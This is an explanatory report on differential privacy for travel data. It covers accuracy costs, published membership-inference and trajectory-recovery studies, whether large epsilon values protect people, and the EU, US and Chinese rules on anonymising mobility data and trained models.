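At ε = 0.5 per trip, the choice of the top three areas was 90–100% accurate. The choices were reliable because a few areas had much larger flows than the rest. The study's percentages match whole numbers of correct choices out of 21 (three areas on each of seven days). The difference between 86% and 90% for Kunduz is therefore one choice, which is too small to show that one setting is better than another.

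The total number of people leaving was always too low because suppression removed small flows, but it was more accurate with more noise. For Kunduz, the total across provinces was 2.6% too low at ε = 1 and 2.0% too low at ε = 0.1, where the noise is greater. This happened because noisy counts below 15 were suppressed. A true count of 10 has a 0.3% chance of reaching 15 at ε = 1, so it is nearly always deleted. At ε = 0.1, the chance is 30%, and the published figure is then at least 15. The extra noise puts some missing trips back into the total by overstating some small flows while others stay at zero, which doesn't help an official who needs to know where those people went.

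Suppression also complicates the comparison between trip-level and person-level protection. For person-level protection, the researchers capped each person's daily trips and scaled the noise to that cap, so the guarantee covers all of a person's trips in a day. The table shows the results for the larger areas (provinces in Afghanistan and districts in Rwanda).

| Event | Error in total, trip protected | Error in total, person's day protected | Top three correct, trip protected | Top three correct, person's day protected |
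|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of Kunduz | 2.0–2.6% | 15.4–18.2% | 90% | 86% |
| Lake Kivu earthquake | 6.2–8.7% | 4.9–5.0% | 90–95% | 100% |

In Kunduz, stronger protection made the total much less accurate, as expected when a cap discards trips. In Rwanda it slightly improved both results, probably again because larger noise lifted more small flows over the threshold, which outweighed the trips lost to the cap. This does not show that person-level protection can be added without losing accuracy. A lower suppression threshold would have improved the totals more directly, without adding noise.

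### How far this applies to roads

A second epidemic study, *A standardised differential privacy framework for epidemiological modeling with mobile phone data* (Savi, Yadav and colleagues, 2023), simulated outbreaks using movements between the 62 counties of New York State. Many of its ten measures, such as the epidemic's size and speed, stayed close to their original values with noise of up to 20 in each count (ε = 0.05 per table). With more noise, the simulated epidemics were too small but spread too fast, because the noise created false links between counties with little real travel. The order of the busiest routes between counties did not change. The supplier had already added an undisclosed amount of noise to the data, so the comparison may understate the full effect.

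Noise should also affect traffic management decisions less when they are based on large flows. An agency should check recall as well as accuracy, since severe congestion is rare, like days that need restrictions. The percentages don't apply directly to traffic management, because they depend on the epidemic model, its 20% threshold, and phone records that only show a trip when someone made calls or sent texts from two different areas. The percentages also measure agreement with decisions based on exact phone data, and those decisions may have been wrong.

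Errors in traffic control are easier to correct than those in the simulated epidemics, because a signal controller soon detects the queue that a bad decision has caused. Fresh noise in the next cycle is also as likely to push the timings the other way. Planners can't correct a new road or bus line this way once it is built, and they usually base it on an origin-destination matrix.

The way an agency handles negative counts can change a road plan. Suppose a main road carries 20,000 trips a day from 5,000 pairs of zones, with four trips from each pair. Laplace noise of scale 10 makes each pair's count nearly useless, but the errors mostly cancel when a planner adds the counts, leaving an error of about 1,000 trips, or 5%. That would seldom change the number of lanes. But if the agency first replaces negative counts with zero, each pair gains 3.4 trips on average, and the forecast for the road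 rises to almost 37,000. The planner might then recommend an unnecessarily wide road. Adding up the trips before removing any negative numbers would avoid this mistake.

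## Do large values of epsilon still protect people in practice?

Many of the settings that kept travel data useful add up to a large ε for each person. The synthetic Porto trips used ε = 10 for a single trip, and the Afghan district tables reached 26 for the average subscriber at ε = 0.5 per trip. Even at ε = 7, an attacker who starts at even odds could become 99.9% certain that someone's records were used, so the formal guarantee at these settings provides almost no protection. Real attackers may be much less successful, but researchers disagree about whether a data holder should rely on that.

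### The case for trusting only the formal limit

A data holder can't recall a table once people have downloaded it, and anyone with a copy can wait for more side information or a better attack. The formal limit holds against both. Attacks keep improving. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on machine learning models that substantially outperforms earlier ones with less than 5% of the computation. *Stolen Memories* (2019) tested an attack on models trained with differential privacy and warned that the practical benefits of a large ε "cannot be taken for granted".

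It is also hard to define a realistic attacker safely. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, review earlier privacy definitions that assume the attacker has incomplete knowledge. One of them would let a data holder publish the entire dataset if each record could be worked out from all the others, for example because the total is public.

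### The case for realistic attackers

Lowy and colleagues nevertheless think that a large ε often protects people. The formal limit allows for an attacker who knows every other record and for data that are as easy to attack as possible. They instead assume an attacker who knows only a pool of people twice the size of the dataset, and that a random half of that pool is in the dataset. They calculated how far a published result can change this attacker's odds and expressed the answer on the same scale as ε.

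One simulation averaged 100 records and added Gaussian noise. With a setting whose ε was at least 10, the ε against the realistic attacker was less than 0.9, which limits the attacker's certainty to about 71%. In another simulation, with six records and two extreme outliers in the pool, an ε of 10 shrank to 0.12, which limits certainty to 53%. An attacker can't separate the outliers' effect from the target's without knowing which outliers are in the data.

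The datasets were small and artificial, but Lowy and colleagues expect the gap to widen as datasets grow. They don't recommend replacing ε with their measure, because an attacker's uncertainty can shrink with each new release. This limitation is serious for travel data because agencies publish new tables every week about people who mostly repeat the same trips.

### Finding out whether someone is in a table of counts

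*A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* provides the most direct test on movement data. The researchers took a month of call records from about 11,000 people in a Latin American city, totaled visits by hour and antenna for groups of 1,000 people, and tried to infer whether each of 50 targets was included in the totals. Earlier attacks of this kind needed real trajectories from thousands of similar people. The new attack was about as successful using only some of the target's visits and artificial trajectories generated from the published totals.

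The table gives the average AUC, which is the chance that the attack ranks a data table containing the target above one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

| Protection | Share of the target's visits known | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.99 |
| ε = 1 for one visit, then counts of 1 deleted | 100% | above 0.97 |
| ε = 1 for one visit, then counts of 1 deleted | 10% | 0.84 |
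| Counts of 5 or less deleted, no noise | 100% | below 0.55 |
| ε = 1 for a person's day | 100% | below 0.55 |

Aggregation alone gave almost no protection, and noise that protects single visits added little. Deleting counts of five or less stopped the attack but removed 99% of the nonzero counts.

The formal limit doesn't predict the difference between protecting a visit and protecting a day. Under day-level protection, ε = 1 per day adds up to 30 over the month. Under simple composition, an attacker could be practically certain in either case. But the researchers used noise with a scale of 1 to protect each visit and 20 to protect each day, when they allowed each person at most 20 visits a day.

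Suppose an attacker knows everyone's records, including the target's, and starts with even odds of guessing whether the target's were counted. Each of the target's visits adds one to a different count. The table compares how often this attacker would guess correctly with the limit given by simple composition.

| Counts the person affects | Noise scale 1: attacker is right | Noise scale 1: formal limit | Noise scale 20: attacker is right | Noise scale 20: formal limit |
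|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 73% | 51% | 51% |
| 10 | 92% | 99.995% | 53% | 62% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | practically 100% | 60% | 99.3% |
| 600 | over 99.9% | practically 100% | 73% | practically 100% |

With noise of scale 20, even this attacker falls far short of the limit for someone with 100 visits. Simple composition adds up the worst case for every count, but the noise is almost never that revealing in all 100 counts at once. An ε of 10 is therefore much more dangerous when it comes from one count than when it is the sum of many small losses. Rounding nearly always recovers a single count published at ε = 10, but if 200 counts each use ε = 0.05, the attacker is right only about 64% of the time.

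A large total ε can therefore greatly overstate the risk, as its defenders argue, and real attackers' lack of information is only part of the reason. But people are protected only if the noise in each count is large. Noise of scale 1 keeps small counts usable but fails to hide anyone who affects dozens of them. Noise of scale 20 hid people in this test, but almost all the counts were five or lower, so the noise overwhelmed them.

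### Predicting where someone will be

An attacker may already know that someone is in the data and want to learn their movements. *What Does The Crowd Say About You?* measured this risk using the 10,000 cards with the most trips in London travel-card records from March 2010. The attacker knew how often each passenger had used each station over three weeks. The attacker then used published passenger counts for each station to help predict which stations each passenger used in each hour of the fourth week.

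On a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker's average error was 0.37 without the totals and 0.15 with them. The totals helped the attacker much less with San Francisco taxis, where the error fell only from 0.65 to 0.56, because taxis have no fixed routine. Passengers lost more privacy at midday, in the evening and at weekends than in the morning rush, when the attacker could already predict many of their trips and the crowd was larger.

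Adding Laplace noise of scale 1 to each count gave passengers almost no extra protection. A more elaborate method with much more noise made predictions considerably worse, but it also left the counts off by an average of about 11 times their true size. With an error that large, a station with 100 people could appear to have 1,200.

This is strong evidence that useful station totals can help someone predict a passenger's movements, but weaker evidence against differential privacy. Some of the attacker's improvement comes from learning when and where Londoners travel in general, which differential privacy isn't designed to hide.

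### Recovering whole trips

*Trajectory Recovery From Ash* (2017) recovered individual trajectories using only counts of the people near each phone antenna at each time. The attack needed no prior knowledge of anyone. It relied on people's movements being regular and differing from one person to the next. On two real datasets, with tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of users, its accuracy was about 73% to 91%. The recovered trajectories have no names, but someone who knows a few of a person's locations could pick out that person's trajectory.

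This attack used counts of the same people over time, with no differential privacy noise. The result is a good reason not to treat exact, frequent counts as anonymous. It doesn't show how well the attack would work on noisy counts, or on a monthly table of trips between large zones.

Buchholz, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstruction Attack on Differential Private Trajectory Protection Mechanisms*, attacked noisy records of individual trips rather than noisy totals. They added noise to 163,006 taxi trips from the T-Drive dataset and 90,146 trips from GeoLife, then trained a neural network to turn the noisy trips back into realistic ones. Noise can make a recorded route zigzag or leave the road, and the network learns to correct such errors.

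One of the two attacked methods adds Laplace noise to each location. The other, called SDD, randomly draws the distance and direction from each point to the next. The table shows how much closer the rebuilt trips were to the real trips than the noisy trips were, measured by the average distance between corresponding points.

| What the attacker has | Noise | Reduction in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Similar real trips and the exact settings | Laplace, ε = 1 or less | over 80% |
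| Similar real trips and the exact settings | Laplace, ε = 10 | 65% |
| Similar real trips and the exact settings | Laplace, ε = 100 | about 30% |
| Similar real trips and the exact settings | SDD, every ε tested | over 68% |
| Trips from the other dataset and the exact settings | SDD, ε = 0.1 | 40–61% |
| Trips from the other dataset, wrong method and wrong ε | Either | from no reduction to 66% |

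The largest reductions are less alarming than they look because the noise was so large to begin with. Buchholz and colleagues set the sensitivity at 16.5 kilometres, the furthest a taxi could drive between two reports. If the scale of the Laplace noise is the sensitivity divided by ε, as is usual, it is 16.5 kilometres at ε = 1 and 1,650 kilometres at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.01, a guess anywhere in the right city would be about 98% closer to the true location than the noisy point. At ε = 1, a trip that is 87% closer to the real one might still be around two kilometres off, which could reveal the district but not the address.

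The SDD result is more worrying because SDD adds much less noise, so the rebuilt trips are closer to the real ones. Its ε is also a poor guide to the risk, since changing ε had little effect on the published trips. Buchholz and colleagues note that a stalker needs only an approximate route. They say they exploited how these methods add noise and found no flaw in differential privacy itself. A data holder can reduce the risk by publishing noisy totals instead of noisy trips.

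### Attacks on trained models

People can also query a trained model without seeing its data. In *Secrets Everywhere*, Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) audited seven models that predict where a person will go next. They trained each model on 2,000 three-day trajectories, using phone data from Shanghai, Shenzhen and the Japanese YJMob100K dataset. To test for memorisation, they compared each training trajectory with at least 100 unseen ones with similar movement patterns, usually in other places. A model that had learned only general patterns should assign them all roughly equal probabilities.

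With a simple neural network, 67% of the Shenzhen trajectories ranked among the most likely tenth of their comparison group, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The figure was 22% for Shanghai and 89% for YJMob100K. The loss curves showed no sign of overfitting, the usual warning that a model is memorising its data. A smaller model didn't prevent memorisation, since the smallest network had the highest average score in Shenzhen.

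The YJMob100K figure may partly reflect which places appeared in the model's training data. The dataset has about 31,000 locations, and 2,000 trajectories probably don't cover them all. A model would assign a higher probability to any trip through places in its training data than to one through places absent from it, even if it hadn't memorized anything about the person who made the trip.

Kouam and colleagues then tested whether memorisation helps an attacker. One simulated attacker knew the first 6 to 24 hours of a trajectory and tried to complete the remaining two to three days. Another knew a person's home and tried to find their workplace. In Shanghai, both needed fewer guesses for people whose data the model had memorised more strongly, but the relationship was weaker in other datasets. The audit shows why such models need protection. However, none of the seven models used differential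 privacy, so it doesn't show how much a large ε would help, and neither do the attacks on trip generators described earlier.

### Who is easiest to find?

Both regular and unusual habits can expose people, depending on what the attacker knows. Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro (2020) studied this with the same London and San Francisco data in *Measuring Membership Privacy on Aggregate Location Time-Series*. When the attacker knew the target's trips in the published week, the easiest London passengers to find used quiet stations at quiet times. These passengers had a pattern no one else shared in about 14 of the week's 168 hours, compared with four hours for the passengers who were hardest to find.

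When the attacker had learned only from earlier weeks, regular weekday commuters were easier to find because they repeated the same pattern. Kouam and colleagues likewise found that the Shenzhen users with the most fixed routines were memorised most. In San Francisco, the taxis that supplied the most data were the most exposed.

A larger group hides people better from an attacker who doesn't know everyone else's movements, because the ordinary variation in a count works like extra noise. If the number of passengers at a busy station normally varies by 50 from one Monday to the next, one more passenger is very hard to detect. But a late train from a quiet station may carry only two people, even in a dataset of millions, so how many people are counted together matters more than the size of the dataset.

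A longer period weakens the individual's protection, since each extra week adds counts that the person affects. Merging cells gives limited protection. Pyrgelis and colleagues reduced the attacker's advantage over guessing by only about 30% when they grouped 20 London stations together, and by about 31% when they replaced hourly counts with weekly ones. Treating central San Francisco as a single zone with one count a week removed 96% of the advantage, but left nothing worth analysing. Rounding worked better in London, where publishing counts in ranges of ten reduced the advantage by 70% to 80% for half of the passengers.

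The London tests of these defences assumed that the attacker knew whether the target had belonged to each of 500 groups over the previous three weeks. Few outsiders could know that, so merging stations probably protects people more in practice than the weak effect in these tests suggests.

### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack sets a lower limit on the risk, because others can repeat it. It also limits how strong the privacy guarantee can be. If an attacker who starts at even odds is right with probability p, then for a guarantee without δ

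ε ≥ ln(p / (1 − p)).

In the test of Google's method, the attacker was right 95.4% of the time about someone with 32 distinct trips in a week, so the ε for that person's week cannot be below 3. The proof gives an upper limit of 21.1, and a gap this wide is typical.

A failed attack does not set an upper limit on the privacy risk, because a small improvement in method can change the result. In the Zero Auxiliary Knowledge study, one version of the attack scored 0.54 on Twitter users in Milan, with ε = 4 for each day of a person's data. A data holder who ran only that test would have concluded that the setting was safe. The researchers then changed how they chose the attack's training examples, and the score rose to 0.83 with the same protection.

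Some tests called membership inference don't measure whether a record was in the training data. *WorldMove, a global open data for human mobility* (2025) reports an attack success rate of 0.5 to 0.6 for its synthetic trips and concludes that they offer strong privacy protection. The test measured how well a classifier could tell real training trips from synthetic ones. A generator that had copied every training trip would also score 0.5, because the copies would be indistinguishable from the originals. A valid test has to compare trips used for training with real trips that were not.

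Averages can also hide the people at greatest risk. An attack that does no better than chance on 45 people and always succeeds on five others has an average AUC of 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

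## What do data protection rules require of travel data and models trained on it?

Data protection laws mostly apply only to information about identifiable people. If travel data count as anonymous, the holder can keep them, share them and train models on them largely free of these laws. The legal test for anonymity therefore determines how much accuracy a data holder must give up. Under a lenient test, it might be enough to delete the small counts and leave the rest exact, while a strict test might require enough noise to hide everything a person did in a month. The data protection laws of the EU, the United States and China don't specify a value of ε at which data become anonymous, so lawyers have to argue from general wording about how much noise is enough.

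### Who could realistically identify a traveller?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Someone is identifiable if the holder or anyone else has means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, given the cost, time and available technology. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, gives the fullest current explanation of this test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). For data to count as anonymous, the chance of identification must be insignificant in reality, though it doesn't have to be zero. It may be insignificant if identification is impossible, would take disproportionate time, money and labour, or is against the law.

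This is closer to the realistic attacker that Lowy and colleagues assumed than to the all-knowing attacker on which the formal limit is based. A company could therefore argue that a large ε is good enough, because nobody who will see its table has everyone else's records.

The EDPB cautions companies against assuming that nobody has a motive to re-identify people in their data. Depending on who could get hold of the data, attackers could include rogue employees, neighbours, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies and criminals. A contract that forbids re-identification can back up technical measures, but it doesn't count as a legal prohibition. The board expects AI agents to make known attacks easier, and advises data holders to reassess their data periodically.

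The protection has to work for every person in the data. If one of 10,000 drivers in a table is exposed, the whole table counts as personal data unless the holder separates the exposed part. A low average attack score is therefore not enough. However, a correct guess about one person does not count as exposure if the attacker can't tell which of the guesses is correct.

Anonymising personal data is a use of that data, so it needs a legal basis such as consent or legitimate interest. A carmaker that collected trip data unlawfully can't make the collection lawful by adding noise afterwards.

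### The 2014 opinion and the raw data

The Article 29 Working Party, the board's predecessor, issued the older guidance, *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014). The working party judged each technique by three risks: singling out one person's records, linking records about the same person, and inferring something about a person. WSGR Data Advisor's *Personal data anonymization and pseudonymization in the EU* (2015) reproduces its ratings, three of which matter most for travel data.

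| Technique | Is singling out still a risk? | Is linking still a risk? | Is inference still a risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding noise to records | Yes | May not be | May not be |
| Aggregation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Differential privacy | May not be | May not be | May not be |

Differential privacy was the only one of the six techniques in that summary without a "yes". However, the Article 29 Working Party removed much of the benefit by considering even differentially private results to be personal data as long as the holder keeps the original data. Its reason was that the holder can still identify people.

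The opinion treats individual travel patterns as personal data, even without names and no matter who holds them, as long as anyone still has the raw records. If a company deletes those records and publishes only high-level statistics, such as a route having 160% more passengers on Mondays than on Tuesdays, the opinion treats the statistics as anonymous.

The condition that the raw data be deleted makes little sense for differential privacy. The guarantee limits what anyone can learn from the published table, and deleting the raw data afterwards doesn't change that table. A holder that keeps the trips can identify travellers from them, but not from the noisy counts. Read literally, the opinion means that adding noise would not improve a carmaker's legal position unless it also deleted the data it needs for next month's table. The opinion is not entirely consistent, since it also allows a third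 party to use anonymised data freely if that party cannot identify anyone.

Its technical advice has aged better. The working party warned that treating each query independently can expose people, and told data holders to keep a history of the queries they answer. In differential privacy, this build-up of risk across queries is called composition. The working party also listed adding too little noise as a common mistake with differential privacy, but did not set a value for ε.

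### The same data can be personal for one party only

The Court of Justice of the EU moved away from the strict reading in September 2025, in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as EDPS v SRB. The EU's Single Resolution Board had collected comments from the former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank and passed some of them to the consulting firm Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The Court ruled that such data are not necessarily personal data for everyone. If the codes effectively prevent the recipient from identifying people, the data may be anonymous for the recipient while remaining personal for the sender.

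The ruling helps a company that keeps raw trips and shares a protected version. The existence of the raw data no longer makes the shared version personal for a recipient that has no realistic way to access them. But the court also held that the sender's duty to inform people depends on the sender's own point of view when it collects the data. The resolution board should have told people that their comments might go to Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. A carmaker that plans to pass coded trips to a city must likewise tell drivers when it collects the data. The court sent the case back to the General Court.

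The draft guidelines of July 2026 build on this ruling. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the final version will replace the 2014 opinion. The public consultation ends on 30 October 2026, as reported in Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Companies that judged a dataset anonymous under the old opinion before the draft came out don't have to repeat the assessment.

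### How differential privacy fits the draft guidelines

The EDPB now proposes three criteria for anonymity. The data should contain no unique combination of values that relates to one person, should not be linkable to other data about the same person, and should not allow specific and meaningful inferences about anyone. Data that meet all three can safely be considered anonymous, while data that fail any of them need further analysis and may still turn out to be anonymous.

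Trajectories can easily identify people even after direct identifiers are removed. In one of the board's examples, a company removes these identifiers from an app's location data but keeps a 24-hour track for each user. One track shows someone in a residential building every night and in a commercial building from nine to five on weekdays. Anyone with the track can infer that person's home and work addresses.

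Totals can also reveal information about one person. In another example, a company publishes the total pay of its six engineers (€550,000), and an internal report gives the total for five of them (€480,000), so the sixth must earn €70,000. A threshold on the size of each total would not prevent this differencing attack, which was described earlier. The board also warns that people can draw conclusions from a missing value, which is a problem for tables that leave small counts blank.

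The board's test for inference is very close to the definition of differential privacy. The data holder runs its anonymisation procedure on the original data and on a copy with everything about one person removed, then compares what someone could infer about that person from each output. If the inference works in the same way for both, it comes from general knowledge about the population and doesn't count against the data being anonymous. For example, the test would allow a guess that a resident of a housing estate works at the port because nearly everyone on the estate does.

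Differential privacy quantifies this comparison. At ε = 0.1 the two inferences are nearly the same, but at ε = 10 this is no longer guaranteed. The draft doesn't specify how similar they have to be. *Anonymisation After SRB*, by digidata, points out that the guidelines do not specify when holders should use differential privacy or any other particular technique.

The board's draft points to the individual as the unit of privacy. It defines a record as everything in the data known to relate to the same individual, and its comparison removes that whole record. A guarantee for a single trip doesn't cover the whole record, as the dispute over Google's flow data showed. Under the draft, a data holder would do better to state ε per person over the whole period of the release.

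Membership inference can also violate the third criterion. Learning that someone is among the twelve people who drove to a clinic on Tuesday morning reveals more about them than learning that they are a carmaker's customer, which is already evident from the car parked outside their house.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission wanted to write a version of the court's approach into the GDPR. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law proposed in November 2025, would add a paragraph to the definition of personal data, according to Privacy World's *Towards a contextual concept of personal data under the GDPR* (2026). Under the paragraph's last and most disputed sentence, quoted in the National Law Review, information would not become personal for a company "merely because a potential subsequent recipient" could identify the person.

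That would matter for travel data because cities pass data on to consultants, universities and open-data portals. Under the draft guidelines, if a company is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who can identify people, the data become personal for the company too. The Commission's sentence would have let a carmaker consider only whether it could identify people itself.

In a joint statement, two regulators, the EDPB and the EDPS (2026), the latter of which supervises the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to reject the change because it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The member states agreed with them, and the Council of the EU announced the states' negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that this position keeps the existing definition. The Brussels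 Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that new wording would clarify when someone is identifiable.

At that point, the European Parliament still had to settle its position before talks between the institutions could begin. Marina Kaljurand, one of the lawmakers drafting that position, had already opposed a new definition of personal data in July (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*). The Commission's wording therefore has little support among those who have to pass it, and data holders should plan on the definition staying as it is.

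### When is a trained model anonymous?

A traffic forecasting model may contain personal data even if nobody publishes the trips it was trained on. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the EDPB concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, as IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* reports, and told regulators to decide case by case.

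Hunton's *EDPB publishes opinion on processing of personal data* sets out the test for whether a model is anonymous. Given the means reasonably likely to be used, both the risk that someone extracts training data directly from the model and the risk that queries return personal data, on purpose or by accident, must be insignificant. PSC Europe's *Processing personal data in AI models* lists what regulators should consider, including differential privacy during training, tests against state-of-the-art attacks, and detailed records of how the developer chose and prepared the data. The opinion does not specify a value of ε for differential privacy.

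What the GDPR requires depends partly on when the developer adds the noise. If a carmaker trains on counts that are already anonymous, the model reveals nothing beyond those counts, and the GDPR should not apply to the training. With DP-SGD, the finished model may be anonymous, but the training still uses real trips and needs a legal basis. Federated learning without added noise also uses personal data, and the resulting model has to pass the same test for anonymity as any other. The next-place predictors that Kouam and colleagues audited would have trouble passing, because they showed signs of memorising training trajectories.

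### Phone networks and connected cars

The EU's e-Privacy Directive of 2002 allows a phone operator to process location data beyond what it needs to carry calls only if the data are anonymous or the customer has consented to their use for a particular service. An operator that wants to sell travel statistics therefore can't rely on its legitimate interests as a legal basis for processing these data, though other companies might be able to.

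In France, operators that turn network signals into crowd statistics anonymise the signals within minutes of collecting them, as the national regulator, the CNIL, expects. The CNIL has been just as strict with other ways of tracking phones. In 2015 it refused to let the advertising company JCDecaux count phones near its billboards in La Défense, a business district next to Paris. JCDecaux planned to record the identifiers that phones broadcast over Wi-Fi and scramble them, but it also wanted to recognise repeat visits. France's highest administrative court upheld the refusal in 2017, because data that let a company recognise the same phone again are not anonymous.

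Anonymising travel data within minutes reduces accuracy in a way that ε doesn't measure. An operator that can't link a phone's morning and evening signals can count the people in an area, but it can't easily reconstruct a long journey or tell a commuter from a tourist. It also can't cap the number of trips each person contributes over a day or a week, because that requires an identifier that lasts for the whole period. A rule requiring rapid anonymisation can therefore make person-level differential privacy harder to apply.

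The EDPB adopted separate guidelines for connected cars in 2021. It treats a connected car as a terminal device, like a phone, so a company generally needs the driver's consent to read data from it unless the data is needed for a service the driver has requested. The board considers location data especially revealing and wants carmakers to process it inside the vehicle where possible. It also expects the level of detail to match the purpose. For example, a weather app should not get the car's position every second, even if the driver has agreed. By the same reasoning, a city that only needs quarter-hour counts has a weak case for collecting second-by-second tracks.

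### Duties to share data

Other EU laws require companies to release more data. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate. A driver can tell the carmaker to send the car's data to a third party, such as a repair shop or a research project. A company with a fleet has the same right, but it needs a legal basis under the GDPR to obtain data about its drivers.

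Public bodies can also demand data under the Data Act, but only when they have an exceptional need. In a public emergency such as a flood, their demands can include personal data, preferably with the identifiers replaced by codes. Outside emergencies, they can demand only non-personal data, for a specific task laid down by law, and only after trying other ways to get the data, including buying it. The Digital Omnibus proposal would limit this power to emergencies. Routine traffic planning is unlikely to qualify under either the current Act or the proposal.

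The rules on intelligent transport systems are more useful to a city. The EU's regulation on real-time traffic information, which has applied since January 2025, lets road authorities request certain data on network use, such as traffic speeds and volumes, from carmakers and navigation companies on fair terms. The regulation does not override the GDPR, so a company that has to share traffic volumes must still decide whether the figures are anonymous. It can't refuse merely because anonymising them takes work.

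### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but about 20 states have passed their own. These laws give extra protection to "precise geolocation", which Virginia and most of the other states define as a location accurate to within 1,750 feet (533 metres). California uses 1,850 feet (564 metres). Circles with these radii cover about 0.9 and 1.0 square kilometres.

A 500-metre grid cell is well inside both limits, but the 1.27-square-kilometre cells in Google's flow data are outside them. Distance is a poor measure of anonymity, because trajectories as coarse as those Farzanehfar and colleagues studied might fall outside the extra rules for precise geolocation and still identify nearly everyone. They would remain ordinary personal data if someone could reasonably link them to a person.

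Most of these states require consent before a company processes precise geolocation. California instead lets people limit how companies use it, and Maryland and Oregon ban its sale.

The state laws don't cover "deidentified" data. Under the usual definition, nobody can reasonably link the data to a person or a device, and the company must take measures to keep it that way, promise publicly not to re-identify anyone, and bind recipients to the same terms by contract. European regulators, by contrast, treat contracts as support for technical protection. California also exempts aggregate information about groups of consumers if nobody can reasonably link it to an individual or household. The definitions of deidentified data and aggregate information don't require companies to add noise.

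Federal enforcement rests on consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused General Motors (GM) of collecting drivers' precise locations, as often as every three seconds, and selling location and driving data without properly informed consent. Some of the data went to agencies that prepare reports for insurers. The final order, from January 2026, bars GM from giving such agencies drivers' location and behaviour data for five years. For 20 years, GM must also get express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from connected vehicles, with exceptions such as emergencies, and must let drivers obtain and delete their data. The case was about consent and disclosure, so it doesn't establish how much noise would make a traffic table safe.

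Different limits apply when a government demands the data. Los Angeles required scooter companies to report each rental's route and where and when it began and ended, but not who the rider was. Justin Sanchez, a rider, sued the city's transport department, arguing that anyone could trace such trips to individuals and that collecting the data was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution.

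A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2022, in Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation. It reasoned that riders voluntarily give their location to the scooter company and so cannot reasonably expect it to stay private. The court distinguished scooter trips from the phone location records that the Supreme Court had protected in 2018, because people carry their phones nearly everywhere but rent scooters only occasionally. It also found that Sanchez had no right to sue under a California electronic privacy law.

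The judgment leaves cities in the western states that the court covers fairly free to demand trip data. The court decided that the riders had no protected expectation of privacy, but it did not find that the data were anonymous. Its reasoning is harder to apply to a private car that records every journey its owner makes, because those records look more like a phone's than a rented scooter's.

### China

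In China, travel data can still be regulated after it is anonymized. The Personal Information Protection Law exempts information that cannot identify anyone and cannot be restored, a test at least as strict on paper as the European one. But provisions on car data that took effect in October 2021 also regulate "important data", to protect national security and the economy instead of individuals. This category includes traffic flows around military sites and government offices, vehicle volumes that reflect economic activity, and personal information about more than 100,000 people.

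Chinese rules require companies to store data classed as important in China and pass a government security assessment before sending it abroad. Adding noise that hides every driver would not exempt a table from these rules if it still showed how many lorries leave a port, and an accurate table could be more sensitive than a noisy one. For personal data, the same rules favour processing inside the car, collecting nothing by default, and recording location no more precisely than the function requires. They class a vehicle's movements as sensitive personal information, which requires separate consent.

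### A city asks a carmaker for quarter-hour counts

Suppose a city wants to know how many trips start in each of its 100 zones in each 15-minute period of the day. A carmaker has 40,000 connected cars there that average three trips a day. That gives 120,000 trips in 9,600 cells, or an average of 12.5 per cell. A central zone in the rush hour might have 60, and a suburb before dawn might have one.

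The carmaker could send the raw trips without names, exact counts with every cell below ten left blank, or differentially private counts. The table shows how each would probably fare.

| What the city gets | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trips without names | Personal data; needs a legal basis, usually consent, and drivers must know who receives them | Precise geolocation; most states with privacy laws require consent, and some ban its sale | Sensitive personal information; needs separate consent |
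| Exact counts of ten or more | Possibly anonymous for the city, if it can't combine tables or other data to expose anyone | Probably deidentified or aggregate; deidentified data also need a public promise and a contract | Probably not personal, but may be important data |
| Differentially private counts | Stronger case for anonymity, but the carmaker must justify ε and the unit of privacy | Same conditions as exact counts; noise is useful evidence of reasonable protection | Same as exact counts; noise doesn't remove the restrictions on important data |

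In Europe, the raw trips would be personal data for the city as well as for the carmaker, because they begin and end at homes and the city could link them to people through parking permits, address registers and perhaps number-plate cameras. The city also asked only for counts, so sending full trips would conflict with the GDPR's rule against using more personal data than the purpose requires. In the United States, state privacy laws would normally cover the carmaker but not the city, because they exempt public bodies. If the carmaker were GM, it would also need express consent under the FTC's order.

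Thresholded counts are the hardest to judge under European law. The city sees no individual trips, and after EDPS v SRB the carmaker's raw records don't automatically make the table personal data for the city. But if the carmaker corrects a table after a driver withdraws consent, or publishes a second one with slightly different zones, subtracting one table from the other may expose a single car. Whether the table is personal data also depends on who will read it. If only three planners have access, few people could use outside knowledge to identify a driver, but if the city posts the table on an open-data portal, the carmaker has to consider what any neighbour, journalist or data broker might know.

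Suppose the carmaker publishes differentially private counts, keeping at most four trips per car per day and protecting everything a car does in a day at ε = 1. It then adds Laplace noise of scale 4 to each count. The average error is about 7% in the central zone with 60 trips and 32% in an average cell, and the noise hides the suburb's single trip. Subtracting one table from another later cannot reveal more than the combined ε allows, so the carmaker can state in advance how much protection remains after each release.

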